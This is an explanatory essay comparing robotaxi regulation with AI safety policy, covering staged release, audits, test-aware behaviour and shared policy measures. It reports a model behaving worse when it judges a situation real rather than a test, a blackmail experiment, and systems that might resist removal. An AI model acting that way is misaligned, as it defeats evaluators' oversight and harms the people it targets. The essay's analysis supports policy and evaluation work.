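Staged release means letting a few people use a system before everyone does. Waymo carried passengers in part of the Phoenix area for years before it operated in five cities, and an AI company can give a new model to some of its staff before releasing it to the public. This limits the damage from failures that appear early. It works less well against a model that behaves well only until it has more access. Staged release also assumes the first stage is the safest, which may be wrong for AI, because a lab's own staff may use the model to help build its successor.

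Outside audits may be the easiest practice to transfer from one concern to the other. The insurance institute IIHS checked the safety records of robotaxi companies, and METR's staff have examined Anthropic's reasoning in a similar way. Both relied heavily on information the companies chose to provide, so both would benefit from a law giving auditors the right to see more.

### A car that recognized its test

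A robotaxi doesn't drive more carefully because an inspector is watching, but some cars have behaved differently under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of these diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They would have kept passing laboratory tests indefinitely. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

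An AI system could learn to behave better in tests than in real situations without any engineer intending it. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved far worse when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was a test.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model misbehaves at some rate d when it thinks its situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test. If there is a probability q that it mistakes a given test for reality, that test catches it with probability q × d. By the reasoning used earlier for Waymo's miles, the number of clean tests needed to show with 95% confidence that d is below a limit r is

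n ≈ 3/(q × r).

The table uses a limit of one failure in 1,000 real situations.

| Chance that the model mistakes a test for reality | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

For a car, q is effectively 100%, so the ordinary formula applies. For a model, nobody knows q, and it will probably fall as models get better at spotting tests. Making the tests realistic, or watching the model in real use as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars, is then more useful than running more tests. Anthropic tried to monitor real use by searching 481 million transcripts. Such a search finds misbehavior only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a small theft but not for something irreversible.

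A robotaxi's mistakes also stay local. One that drives into a closed lane endangers the road workers and drivers near it, and even an error shared by a whole fleet does harm only on the roads where the fleet drives. By contrast, a system that handles purchasing for thousands of firms could interrupt supplies to all of them on the same day.

California could also take Waymo off its freeways, and passengers could still take a taxi or drive themselves. A regulator that withdrew permission from the purchasing system would have to find thousands of firms another way to buy supplies, and the withdrawal wouldn't affect a copy of the system on a computer in another country. Regulators can learn a lot from robotaxis about testing, reporting and auditing, but very little about removing a system that people can't do without or that resists removal.

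### Measures that both sides signed

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" forecast very different futures, but a joint statement from the two sides, published in Asterisk in November 2025, endorsed a list of policies. Most of these would help with both kinds of failure.

| Measure | Against reliability failures | Against misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and interpretability | Helps explain why a model makes mistakes | Helps reveal aims that nobody intended |
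| No autonomous control of critical systems by current AI | Keeps an error from spreading to vital services | Limits what the system can reach |
| Regular independent audits during training and at the end | Finds weaknesses before customers do | May find dangerous behavior before release |
| Disclosure of safety measures, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Makes known defects harder to hide | Makes warning signs harder to hide |
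| Technical expertise in government | Lets regulators judge a company's repairs | Lets them judge its claims about risk |

The five authors count nuclear weapons, data centers, government decisions and tech companies themselves among critical systems. They also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't rely on alignment as the last line of defense. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement is striking because they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of AI risks. All five also agreed that very rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

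The two sides agree on these measures partly because each expects something different from them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls other than alignment will help people manage AI. "AI 2027" says the same of weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so alignment has to work by then. For now, the same audits are useful to both sides. If systems became much stronger, Narayanan and Kapoor would want to keep improving the audits, while the other side might no longer trust them.

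The list also leaves out most of what worries Mollick. It contains nothing about how companies should use AI alongside their workers or what schools should do, and the only economic measure is general support for spreading AI through the economy. The two groups disagree about advanced AI, and the common ground they found was also about advanced AI, so someone who accepts the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite the statement as an example of such distraction.

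### Where people still have to choose

Even someone who ranks one concern well above the other should usually put some money into both, because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem tend to do the most good. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the benefit of spending x on a problem grows with the square root of x, and that a given amount does twice as much good when spent on the long-range concern. With a total budget B, the benefit is

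2√x + √(B − x),

where x is the amount for the long-range concern. This is largest when x is four times B − x, an 80–20 split. If present harms are the better use of money by the same margin, the split is the other way round. The result depends on steadily diminishing returns. It would be wrong for a protection that is useless until complete, such as a security system that leaves one door open.

Legislators can't always keep the two concerns separate, because they have to decide which systems a law covers. When California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he objected that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialized ones that could be just as disruptive, according to Swoboda and colleagues. The Dutch tax authority's risk model and Epic's sepsis tool were both specialized systems, and a law for a handful of frontier developers would have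 missed them. Enforcing a law that covered every such system would take many more inspectors, and the few who can test a frontier model might spend their time checking systems in benefit offices and hospitals instead.

The pace of development is a harder choice because the two concerns can conflict. Damien Charlotin credits better models and tools with much of the fall in invented legal citations. If he is right, pausing the training of frontier models for a year would probably leave courts with more invented citations than they would otherwise see. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's fears would gladly accept that, but someone who thinks the danger is decades away would see a year of avoidable errors for very little benefit.
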